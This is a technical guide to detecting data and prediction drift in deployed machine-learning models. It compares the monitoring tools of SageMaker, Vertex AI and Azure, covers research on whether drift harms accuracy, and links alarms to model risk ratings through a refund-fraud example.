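The first file, statistics.json, describes each feature. For a numeric feature, it contains the counts of present and missing values, the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum and maximum, and a histogram. The service computes the same statistics for current data efficiently by using sketches, small summaries that it can update with each new record and merge later. The sketch for a mean is a count and a sum, so combining 24 hourly sketches gives the exact mean for the day. Histograms need an approximate sketch, because an exact one would require keeping every value.

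The second file, constraints.json, contains rules that the software inferred from the data: each feature's type, the share of values present, whether a number can be negative, and the permitted values of any text feature that takes only a few. It also contains the thresholds. Someone who knows the data should read this file before using it. For example, if the training data contained no refunds for gift cards, the software would treat "gift card" as an unknown category.

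### Choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline

SageMaker usually compares production data with a fixed baseline, the training data. Google's service can compare it with either the training data or earlier production data. In the older version, v1, a difference from the training data is "training-serving skew", and a change from earlier production data is "inference drift".

Azure's ready-made setup compares current data with recent production data, so the team need not supply any training data. Microsoft, however, recommends training data as the baseline for data drift and validation data, which the model did not learn from, as the baseline for prediction drift. Slow change is harder to detect when the baseline is recent production data.

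Suppose large refunds start at 20% of requests and rise by half a percentage point a week, reaching 46% by the end of the year. A monitor that compares each week with the one before measures a change of 0.005 every time, so it never raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.1. A monitor that compares each week with a fixed baseline of 20% raises an alarm in week 21, when the difference passes 0.1.

A moving baseline also absorbs faults. If a broken table join fills a field with zeros, the first bad week sets off an alarm. If nobody repairs the join, the second week looks normal because the baseline now contains the zeros too, and the eventual repair sets off another alarm.

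Training data can make a poor fixed baseline. Developers often train fraud models on data with extra fraud cases, because real fraud is rare. Live traffic will differ from that data from the first day, so a sample of ordinary traffic from around the release makes a better baseline. The team also has to replace a fixed baseline whenever it retrains the model. Google's v2 makes this harder to forget by attaching each monitor to one version of a model.

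Fixed and moving baselines work well together because the fixed one helps detect gradual change and the moving one helps detect sudden breaks. Google's example of a moving baseline compares the last 24 hours with the same 24 hours a week earlier, so a Monday is compared with the previous Monday rather than with a quiet Sunday. In Azure, the team must make sure the two periods don't overlap. If the current window covers the last seven days, the reference data must end at least seven days before the run. Azure's default leaves a margin by ending the reference data two window lengths before the run.

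### Choosing signals and thresholds

SageMaker has four types of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it needs besides captured data |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Whether current data match the baseline | Nothing |
| Model quality | Whether predictions match the correct answers | Correct answers with matching identifiers |
| Bias drift | Whether outcomes for groups of people differ by more than an acceptable amount | The group each person belongs to, and for some metrics the correct answers |
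| Feature attribution drift | Whether the features that most influence predictions have changed | Attribution scores from the training data |

Most teams can start by monitoring data quality, since this doesn't require correct answers to compare predictions against. Google's Vertex AI Model Monitoring v2 and Azure Machine Learning also offer prediction drift as a separate signal.

Feature attribution measures how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SageMaker ranks features by this measure in the training data and again in current data, then computes a number between 0 and 1 that falls when formerly important features lose rank. It raises an alert below 0.9, and Microsoft uses the same threshold in a sample configuration. This threshold allows fairly large changes in rank. Suppose the refund model's four features have training scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the most important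 feature drops to third place and the others keep their order, the result is 0.91 and there is no alert. If it drops to last place instead, the result is 0.89 and SageMaker raises an alert.

Nigenda and colleagues tested the bias monitor on public data about adults' incomes. The metric was the difference between two groups in the share of people with a positive label, and its true value was −0.199. The monitor repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty in the metric, and raised an alarm if the metric appeared to lie outside an acceptable range. The monitor was almost always right with about 2,000 records. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the true value was within the range or far outside it, and slightly less often when the value was just outside.

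They settled on 200 records and five rounds of resampling, which looks too low. Five rounds was the only setting that still gave noticeable errors on large samples with no excess bias. With accuracy just above 80%, nearly one run in five could also raise a false alarm, which could mean four a day on an hourly schedule. But the test was hard because the acceptable range extended only 10% beyond the true value.

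SageMaker's default threshold for data drift is 0.1. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* lists the KS statistic for numerical data and a choice of L-infinity distance or a chi-squared test for categorical data. The shift in refund amounts has a KS statistic of exactly 0.10, so the service would not report it, because it flags only values above the threshold. A team can choose a "robust" version of the comparison for small samples. Nigenda and colleagues designed their tests to estimate how likely it is that the current data come from a distribution within a chosen distance of the baseline. This is close to the tolerance-based test that Potgieter and colleagues proposed for banks.

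Amazon's documentation is inconsistent about which metrics Model Monitor supports. AWS's good-practice guidance lists Jensen-Shannon divergence and PSI, but neither is an option in the constraints file, so a team that wants them has to supply its own analysis code. Azure has both built in, along with Wasserstein distance, and Google's v2 has Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Copying a sample threshold from Azure is no safer than copying one from Google. One sample configuration from Microsoft sets a limit of 0.01 on Jensen-Shannon distance. The refund shift is 0.088, almost nine times that limit. Even with no drift, sampling noise across ten bins would average at least 0.01 unless there were more than 10,000 records.

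### Scheduling the jobs

SageMaker stores data by the hour. Monitoring jobs can run as often as once an hour or as rarely as once a day, according to AWS's *The cron expression for monitoring schedule*. A job may start up to 20 minutes late. Nigenda and colleagues say they added random delays because otherwise every customer's job would start at the top of the hour.

The length of the window matters more than the starting time. AWS limits it to 24 hours, which is too short for models with little traffic. If the shop received only 50 refund requests a week, it would have about seven in a day's data. SageMaker's simple comparison, applied to the three refund bins, would then exceed 0.1 on about 60% of days even with no drift. At 1,000 requests a week, or 143 a day, that would fall to about 2% of days. This is tolerable for one feature, but 50 such features would produce about one false alarm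 a day.

Microsoft recommends daily runs only for models that collect enough data in a day, and weekly or monthly runs for others. Google warns that drift values become volatile when the sample is small, and suggests a longer window. The refund shop would do better with a weekly window, which both services allow.

To set a threshold from historical data, a team needs the metric for every past week, and the services also differ in how easily a team can compute those values. Google's v2 lets a team specify the start and end of a period, so a team that has logged the data can compute them. Azure's older dataset monitor had a backfill function for this, but Microsoft says the current service doesn't support it, so Azure users would have to run the calculation in their own code.

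### Reading the violations report

Each SageMaker job compares current data with the two baseline files and writes a list of violations. Each entry gives the feature, the type of check that failed and a short description. AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)* defines six types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Check | What triggers it | Example from the refund model |
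|---|---|---|
| data_type_check | Too many values of the wrong type | Prices arrive as text |
| completeness_check | Too many missing values | Account age is often blank |
| baseline_drift_check | Drift metric above the threshold | Large refunds become much more common |
| missing_column_check | Fewer columns than the baseline | An upstream team deletes a field |
| extra_column_check | More columns than the baseline | An upstream team adds a field |
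| categorical_values_check | Too many unknown categories | The shop starts selling furniture |

Only baseline_drift_check uses a drift metric. The other five checks mostly find faults in the data pipeline, and an engineer should look at these faults first because they can also cause the drift. Nigenda and colleagues describe a lender that made age an optional field on its loan application. The training data had always included an age, and Model Monitor alerted the staff to the change. In another example, an upstream service stops converting a category into separate yes-or-no columns, which triggers an alert about the number of columns. The quickest fix in that case may be to undo the latest release.

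The two column checks compare only the number of columns, so replacing one column with another would not trigger either. A switch from feet to inches doesn't change the data type, completeness or columns, so only the drift check can detect it.

Azure has similar checks for missing values, wrong types and values outside the baseline's range, and reports each as a rate. Its results page lists the features that crossed a threshold, and staff can open any of them to compare the two distributions.

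### Routing alerts

SageMaker sends its results to CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service, where the team sets alarms on individual features. Google sends alerts by email or through the notification channels of its own monitoring service. By default, Azure emails the person who set up the monitor, but a shared address is safer because that person may change jobs.

Azure can also pass an alert to other software through a service called Event Grid. Microsoft tells users to select the "Run status changed" event, with a filter for crossed thresholds, rather than "Dataset drift detected", which belongs to an older drift feature.

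Both Amazon and Microsoft suggest that an alert could start retraining automatically. Nigenda and colleagues support the idea with a simulation. They used a model with one input and changed the true relationship between input and answer after every 100 examples. One system retrained at regular intervals, and the other retrained when its error over the last 100 examples passed a limit. For the same number of retrainings, the second system had a clearly lower error.

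This is evidence for retraining when the model's errors rise, not for retraining when a drift metric rises. The simulated system had every correct answer immediately, and each retraining produced a perfect model. A company that retrains after every data drift alarm has neither advantage. If a broken pipeline caused the alarm, the company will train the new model on broken data, so a person should check the cause before retraining.

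### Limits and current status

SageMaker and Google's v2 explicitly limit their statistics to tabular data. SageMaker can therefore monitor an image classifier's output labels but not its input images, while Google's v2 supports only tabular models. Azure's built-in drift signals are also for tabular data, but it has a preview feature that uses a GPT model to score text from question-answering systems.

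Customers can extend SageMaker with their own analysis code, packaged as a container, but Nigenda and colleagues found that only one in three chose to. In the paper's example for text, the code converts each input into an embedding, measures its average similarity to the training texts, and reports drift when the average over a period falls too low. SageMaker can't monitor an endpoint that hosts several models, and it treats a chain of models on one endpoint as a single unit.

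| Service | Status in late 2026 | Usual or ready-made baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Model Monitor | Closed to new customers, no new features planned | Training data |
| Google Model Monitoring v1 | Generally available, maintained as it is | Training data or earlier production data |
| Google Model Monitoring v2 | Preview, free of charge | The team chooses |
| Azure Machine Learning monitoring | Generally available, some signals in preview | Recent production data |

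Google is merging Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its manual uses both names. The monitoring service has two versions. Google Cloud recommends v1 for customers who need production-level support for a model on one of its endpoints, and v2 for everything else. Teams can run both during a migration.

Azure's service has been open to all customers since February 2024, according to Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2024), and the service's manual contains no closure notice like Amazon's. The signals for feature attribution and model performance are still previews, which Microsoft advises against using in production. The consultancy XTIVIA lists September 1, 2025 as the retirement date of Azure's previous drift feature. Microsoft stopped supporting version 1 of its Azure programming kit on June 30, 2026, according to Board's *Azure ML*,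 a software vendor's help page. The current monitoring service uses version 2.

### Amazon's open-source replacements

AWS points customers to seven sample setups in a public code repository as a replacement for Model Monitor. Four monitor drift and model quality, two score the output of language models, and one tracks hardware use and cost. The drift setups use Evidently AI, an open-source library, to compute PSI and KS statistics for every feature, and MLflow to store the results with the model's training records. Customers can change any part of the code, but they have to maintain it.

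The samples have different default alarms. The sample for batch predictions sends an alert when more than 30% of features have drifted. A simpler sample for live endpoints sends one when more than 5% have drifted, or when a feature the team has marked as critical drifts. If 3 of 20 features (15%) have drifted, only the live-endpoint sample sends an alert.

With 20 features, the 30% setting in the first sample requires seven drifted features to trigger an alarm, and the 5% setting in the second requires two. If each feature's test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, two or more features will appear to have drifted in 26% of runs with no drift, while seven or more almost never will. The 5% setting therefore produces many false alarms, while the 30% setting can miss a serious fault in a single feature. A sensible compromise is to list the critical features by name and raise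 the general limit.

The default alarms for model quality also need checking. One sample alerts when accuracy falls below 0.80, AUC below 0.75, or F1, which combines precision with the share of actual cases found, below 0.70. In the refund shop's baseline, 3.6% of requests are fraudulent, so a model that approved every request would be 96.4% accurate and would not trigger the accuracy alarm. It would catch no fraud, and its F1 of zero would trigger the F1 alarm.

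## Finding out whether drift has made the model worse

As the example of electronics and clothing showed, input drift doesn't always make the refund model worse, and the model can get worse even when its inputs haven't changed.

Refund amounts can also drift without raising the model's error rate. During a holiday sale, refunds above $100 rise from 20% of requests to 45%, and refunds up to $25 fall from 50% to 25%. The PSI is 0.38, above the customary upper cut-off of 0.25. But if the model misjudges 4% of requests in each of the three bins, both before and during the sale, its overall error rate stays at 4%.

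After the sale, the shop automatically approves 5,000 small requests a month. About 1% are fraudulent, so it misses 50 frauds. Then people learn that nobody opens small parcels, and fraud among these requests rises to 5%. The shop now misses 250 frauds a month. If the mix of amounts, item types, account ages and refund histories stays the same, data drift and prediction drift are both zero.

### Harmless drift in experiments

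Researchers have found harmless drift in real data as well as in invented examples. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect shifts in images, using 10 to 10,000 new images at a time. Comparing the model's output probabilities worked best, detecting 51% of the simulated shifts with 200 images and 79% with 10,000. In another experiment, the baseline photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The tests correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a statistically significant but harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

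*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern during the pandemic. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group from 2016 to 2020, and a model that checks for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived, a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the drift after a delay, but the model's AUC barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor drift as well as performance. A team that only wants to know whether the model got worse would count the same result as a false alarm.

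However, the stable AUC is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings moved more.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated drift from harm more cleanly. They altered the internal representations of two X-ray models only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. Across 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur and rotation, the alarm rate was 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

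They also checked which drift signals predict harm. For the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, the change in average output probability was the best predictor. Its error was less than half that of guessing the average harm, while drift in the representation did no better than the guess. For AUC and F1 the order was reversed, so a team should decide which kind of error matters before it picks a signal. Both models were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the tests with unchanged outputs gave the same result on two somewhat better models.

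### Why inputs alone are not enough

The same 5,000 small requests could arrive next month with either 50 or 250 of them fraudulent. A monitor that uses only the model's inputs and outputs would get identical data in both cases, so it would be equally likely to raise an alarm. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it would catch the fivefold rise in fraud 5% of the time, and neither a better metric nor a larger sample would improve on that.

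Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy after a shift is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. Even a team that knows the baseline distribution P(X,Y) and the current P(X) perfectly can't work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless its assumptions about the shift leave only one possible current P(Y|X). If they do, the team could also use that P(Y|X) to build the best possible model.

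Two assumptions are common. Under **covariate shift**, P(Y|X) stays the same and every current kind of input also occurs in the baseline. The team can then weight each baseline error by the ratio of the current P(X) to the baseline P(X). Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For the shop, this would mean more fraudsters of the same kind as before.

The choice between them can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a simple model flags every request from a new account and passes every request from an old one, and new accounts then rise from 240 to 320 of every 1,000 requests.

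| Per 1,000 requests | Baseline | Now, under covariate shift | Now, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new accounts | 240 | 320 | 320 |
| Fraudulent | 100 | 116 | 300 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 36 | 120 |

Under covariate shift the model misses slightly fewer frauds, and under label shift it misses three times as many. The inputs are the same in both columns, so you can't tell from them which shift has occurred.

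Methods that rely on one assumption can still be useful where there is a reason to believe it. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for example, covers how to detect a change without correct answers when only the frequency of each class changes. But Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that real changes are often messier. A flu season changes how many patients have the disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms.

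### Late answers and small samples

The most dependable check is to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers, even if these come late. When the shop learns the outcome of a refund request, software uses the request's ID to match the outcome to the stored score, then computes an error rate for each week of requests.

The week should be when the customer made the request, not when the answer arrived. The shop also has to wait until most answers are in. If nearly all frauds come to light within 60 days, it can judge the requests from early March in early May. If it judged them in late March, many of the frauds would still count as honest requests, and the model would look better than it is. A dataset of completed loans has a related problem, because it includes recent loans only if they ended early. Leest and colleagues therefore used only the first 24 months of their evaluation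 period for loan defaults.

A small random sample is much faster. Each month the shop could open 200 parcels from the 5,000 small returns it approved automatically, and treat six or more frauds as an alarm. If 1% of these returns were fraudulent, the shop would get a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If fraud rose to 5%, the sample would reveal the rise in 94% of months, even though every drift metric is zero.

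The sample of cases checked has to match current traffic. In an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, because 90% of its patients are men. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false. If the patient population shifts to 90% women and the hospital keeps the old sample, it will still measure 9% false alerts, although the true rate is about 19%.

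Rabanser and colleagues suggested having experts label the cases that have changed most, which are those that a classifier test most confidently identifies as current. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. But these cases are not typical, so the model's error on them can exaggerate its overall error. The method also can't direct experts to the new refund frauds, because their inputs look like those of other cases.

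### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a team doesn't have the correct answers for current data, it can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own prediction. The simplest estimate is the average confidence. If that is 0.93, the team expects 93% of predictions to be right. But models often stay confident on unfamiliar data where they make more mistakes.

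In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows.

1. Run the model on labeled baseline data that it did not learn from, and count the errors. Suppose the refund model misjudges 40 of 1,000 requests.

2. Find the confidence level that exactly 40 of those 1,000 requests fall below, say 0.62.

3. Run the model on current requests and count how many fall below 0.62. If 90 of 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 9%.

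The method works as long as the share of low-confidence requests continues to match the share of errors, even if the 40 low-confidence requests aren't the 40 that the model got wrong.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in some of Garg and colleagues' experiments. They first adjusted the models' confidence using baseline data. The version of ATC shown uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

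| Data and type of shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 images, artificial corruption | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was clearly better than average confidence in all five cases. But with new subgroups its estimate was off by 11 points, more than many of the accuracy losses a team would want to detect. In the shop's case, the model's confidence stays the same because the inputs do, so ATC would give the same error estimate whether the model missed 50 frauds or 250.

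### Alarms that respond to errors

When correct answers arrive, a team can test for a rise in errors instead of a change in the data. But repeated checking inflates false alarms in this test too. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate had a false alarm rate near 10% when they checked it once, but the rate quickly rose above that when they kept checking as data accumulated.

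Their own test avoids this. The team first chooses a tolerance, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate. It computes an upper confidence bound, U, on the baseline error rate from labeled data. As each current answer arrives, software updates a lower confidence bound, L, on the average error rate so far. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with a chosen probability of holding at every point in time. The team can therefore check the bound as often as it likes, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

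This makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive. In their simulations, 1,000 baseline cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points between the measured error rate and U. With the same margin, a refund model with a 4% baseline error rate would trigger the alarm only if the lower bound rose above 11.5%. A lasting rise in the error rate to 10% would exceed the tolerance but would almost never trigger the alarm, however long the shop waited. A larger labeled baseline narrows the margin.

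Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They fed it images they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line. Only the moved images consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person.

Averaging all errors since release can also delay the detection of a recent increase. Suppose the refund model has a 4% error rate on its first 10,000 requests and a 14% error rate afterwards. The running average will not pass 9% until another 10,000 requests have come in. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm rather than the probability of ever having one. If each test has a false alarm probability of 5%, that average may be as short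 as 20 steps, so each test needs a much stricter limit.

Later work followed both routes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method has a shorter expected detection delay when the rise in error is larger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the running average while limiting false alarms, so a long good period can dilute a later rise in error there too.

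### Harm tests without correct answers

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the sequential test for use when answers never arrive in time. A second model predicts how large the first model's error will be on each case. The researchers use labeled baseline data to choose a cut-off for flagging large errors, so that no more than 20% of the flagged cases are wrongly flagged. After deployment, software tracks the share of cases flagged, subtracts the baseline share of wrongly flagged cases and a margin for chance, and raises an alarm when the result is too high.

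The second model can be fairly poor at predicting errors. In experiments with 7,273 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, it generally explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The test still caught 83% of the shifts that it would have flagged with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67% of the shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

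The test did less well on natural shifts. The researchers trained income models on US census data from single states in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The test caught 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much. The false alarm guarantee depends on wrong picks not becoming more common after release, which nobody can check without the correct answers.

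*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that instead uses disagreement between versions of a classifier. The classifier's last layer represents many plausible sets of weights rather than one. For each batch of current cases, software samples many versions of the classifier and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main prediction. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of baseline batches. The versions should mostly agree on familiar cases and disagree where the training data left the answer open. Unlike most earlier disagreement methods, this one doesn't need the training data after release, which is useful when those data are patient records. The paper reports that, in tests that included predicting deaths among hospital patients, the method raised few alarms on harmless shifts and detected harmful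 ones about as well as older methods.

A broken pipeline can make a label-free estimate less accurate than simply assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues showed this with the model that predicts which music subscribers will cancel. When listeners' behavior changed, reweighting the baseline errors gave an F1 estimate off by only 0.01. When a simulated join failure filled half of the activity records with zeros, the estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming no change would have given an error of 0.09.

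Their solution, published in October 2026, is to reproduce the fault in labeled baseline data. They then reweight those data to match the current population, using only features the fault didn't affect, and run the model on the result. On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The method requires engineers to have identified the fault. It also missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week of a trial on the subscriber data, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

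All of these label-free methods would miss the shop's new frauds, because they are least useful against people who deliberately imitate ordinary customers. They are most useful when the model receives cases that are hard for it to classify.

### What to check after an alarm

Checking the data pipeline still comes first, because a fault there also spoils every later estimate. The largest of several faults may not be the most urgent. In the subscriber trial, a failed join affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed code for payment methods did more damage.

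Repairing a data fault can even lower a performance score. In week 12 of the same trial, restoring up-to-date listening data would have reduced F1, because the model would have missed more cancellations. The shop should normally fix the fault anyway, but it may have to adjust the cutoff score at which staff review a request.

If the pipeline is sound, the next possibility is that the population has changed. The shop can compare the current mix of requests with the baseline and apply the old error rate for each type. Suppose the model used to misjudge 2% of small requests and 8% of large ones. If large requests rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the expected error rate rises from 3.2% to 5%, even if the error rate for each type stays the same. A type of request that was not in the baseline has no old error rate, so the shop has to label some examples.

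The remaining explanation is that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, and testing for this requires current answers. If a random sample of 400 requests contains about 20 errors, the new mix explains the 5% error rate. If it contains 36 errors, or 9%, something else has changed, and comparing the error rates for small and large requests helps locate the problem. The shop should draw such samples on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms, because a change in this relation alone doesn't set off a drift alarm.

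### When retraining helps or hurts

Retraining is most likely to help when the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed and the company has enough recent, correct answers for the model to learn the new one. It can also help when the population has moved towards cases on which the model was always weak, because the new data contain more of those cases.

Retraining after a harmless shift costs money and may introduce new mistakes. A model retrained for a holiday sale might be ready just as ordinary traffic returns. If a company retrains on data from a broken pipeline, the new model may fail once an engineer repairs the pipeline.

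A less obvious danger is retraining before all the outcomes are known. Suppose 5% of small requests are fraudulent, but only two in five frauds come to light within a month. If a company retrains on last month's data and counts every unreported fraud as honest, the model will learn a fraud rate of 2%. The company would do better to wait for more frauds to come to light, or to train on requests where staff have opened the parcel.

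Even with perfect answers, retraining may not solve the shop's problem. If the new frauds match honest requests on every feature, the model can't raise the frauds' scores without also raising those of the honest requests. The shop would then have to collect new information, such as the weight of the returned parcel, or inspect more parcels.

Before replacing the old model, the shop should test both models on the same recent requests, using answers that neither was trained on. The monthly sample of 200 parcels would contain only about ten frauds, which is enough to reveal the rise in fraud but too few to tell which of two similar models catches more of it. The shop would have to open more parcels or combine several months' samples to make that comparison.

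## Giving models a risk rating and acting on it

The shop should decide how many parcels to open, and whether to keep paying refunds automatically in the meantime, based on how much harm the model's mistakes can do. Staff can assess that harm in advance and record it as an impact rating, so they don't have to assess it during an incident.

### Where SageMaker keeps the rating

In SageMaker, a person enters the risk rating on a model card, a structured document about one model. The software doesn't compute the rating from the model's predictions or errors. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards*, the card has a text field for the reasons behind the rating. Any edit to the card, except a change in its approval status, creates a new version, so an auditor can see when someone changed the rating and what reasons they gave.

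The ratings also appear next to the status of each model's monitors, on a page that lists every model in the account. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Dashboard*, the status is "None" if nobody has scheduled a monitor, "Inactive" if someone has switched it off, and otherwise either "OK" or the date and time of an alert. "OK" means recent runs found too few violations to raise an alert, so they may still have found some. The page is probably most useful for finding models with a high risk rating and no working monitor.

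The dashboard shows a model's risk rating next to its alerts, but the rating does not change how the alerts work. AWS says Model Monitor and model cards have no native integration, though a team can upload monitoring results to a card. The default drift threshold of 0.1 is therefore the same for models rated low and high. A team that wants a high-rated model's alerts to page an engineer at night must set that up itself.

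### What the rating should rest on

AWS describes the rating as a measure of business impact, which is too narrow when mistakes harm people outside the business. If a model wrongly rejects a prospective tenant, the landlord may lose nothing because someone else takes the flat. A rating should reflect what decision the model affects, who is harmed by a mistake, whether anyone can undo it, and how many mistakes could happen before somebody notices.

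For the refund model, the answers might look like this:

| Consideration | Refund model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the shop pays at once or staff look at the request first | Medium |
| People | The shop loses money, and some honest customers wait longer | Low |
| Reversibility | The shop can still pay a delayed refund, but it rarely recovers money from a fraudster | Medium |
| Scale | 1,000 requests a week | Medium |

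Half the shop's refunds are about $15, 30% are $50 and 20% are $200, for a total of $62,500 a week. If 3.6% of that money goes to fraudulent requests, a model that stopped flagging anything would let through up to $2,250 of fraud a week. The loss would grow if fraudsters noticed. For a shop of this size, a medium rating seems right. If the model could refuse refunds without a person reviewing them, honest customers would bear more of the harm, and the rating should be high.

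A reasonable way to combine the four levels is to take the highest of the first three and let scale move it up or down by one step. Averaging all four could give a low rating to a model that can cause serious, irreversible harm, because the other three levels might be low. Taking the highest of all four would give a large company's email sorter a high rating just because it handles millions of messages.

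The team should also rate the model as if it had no monitor. Otherwise, good monitoring may lead the team to give the model a lower risk rating, which someone may later use to justify cutting the monitoring.

### Combining the rating with the alarm

The rating indicates how much a failure would matter, and the alarm is evidence that one may have happened. The table lists a suggested response for each combination of rating and alarm. A company should adjust the deadlines to suit its staff and the losses it could face.

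| What staff know | Low rating | Medium rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm, cause unknown | Log it | Investigate within a week | Investigate the same day and check a sample of correct answers |
| No working monitor | Fix it at the next review | Fix it within a week | Fix it the same day, with staff checking decisions until then |
| Data fault, effect on errors unknown | Repair it in the next release | Repair it within days | Send decisions to staff until the repair |
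| More errors than the company tolerates | Schedule a correction | Send more cases to staff and correct the model | Take the model out of service |

During the holiday sale described earlier, the PSI for refund amounts reached 0.38. According to the table, staff would investigate within a week, identify the sale as the cause, check that the monthly sample of parcels contained no unusual number of frauds, and close the alarm. If the sample of 200 parcels contained ten frauds some months later, without any drift alarm, the last row would apply and the shop would send more small refunds to staff. Staff must therefore be able to apply that row without a drift alarm.

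Drift alone is seldom a good reason to take a model out of service, because a drift alarm doesn't show the cause or the harm. But if a model's mistakes are irreversible and staff can easily take over its work for a day, it makes sense to pause it at the first alarm.

Taking a model out of service is only safe if something can replace it. AWS's example of a high-impact model is one that detects cyber attacks, and switching it off would leave the company with no detection. The team should choose a fallback when it assigns the rating, and test that fallback before it is needed. The fallback might be an earlier version of the model, a simple rule or a staff rota.

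### Setting thresholds and review intervals by rating

A higher rating justifies a more sensitive alarm, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Investigating an alarm is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the alarm is correct, L is the loss that an investigation would prevent, and c is the cost of investigating. Suppose an investigation takes $500 of staff time, and a failure of the refund model would otherwise go unnoticed for four weeks and cost $9,000. Investigating pays if more than one alarm in 18 is correct. For a model whose failure would cost $900, more than half the alarms would have to be correct. For one whose failure would cost $900,000, one in 1,800 would be enough.

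In practice, staff stop reading alarms long before they have seen 1,800 false ones. It is better to decide how many false alarms they can handle in a year and give the high-rated models a larger share. Suppose a company has ten models, two of them rated high, and staff can handle 24 false alarms a year. It could allow eight for each high-rated model and one for each of the others. Under the procedure that sets thresholds from 104 weeks of history, a high-rated model's threshold would then lie between its 16th- and 17th-highest weekly values, and any other model's between its second- and third-highest.

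A lower threshold doesn't help when the inputs stay the same, so a model with a high risk rating should also have more of its cases checked against the correct answer. With a sample of 200 parcels and an alarm at six frauds, the shop would detect a rise in fraud from 1% to 2% in only about 21% of months. With 1,000 parcels and an alarm at 17 frauds, it would detect the rise in about 78% of months, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of months. Checking that many cases is probably too much work for $15 refunds, but it could be worthwhile for loans.

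The loss per week also limits the time between checks. If the shop can accept losing $5,000 before anyone acts, and a complete failure costs $2,250 a week, it has a little over two weeks to respond. That is just enough for a weekly monitoring job followed by up to a week of investigation. A model that could lose $5,000 in a day needs daily checks or a limit on what it can approve without human review.

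### What US bank regulators ask for

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

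Under the new guidance, a bank judges a model's "materiality" by its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. As for purpose, models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. The Federal Reserve text separates materiality from "inherent risk", the chance that a model is wrong, which depends on things like complexity and data quality. The distinction is useful because a simple, accurate model can still be used for very important decisions.

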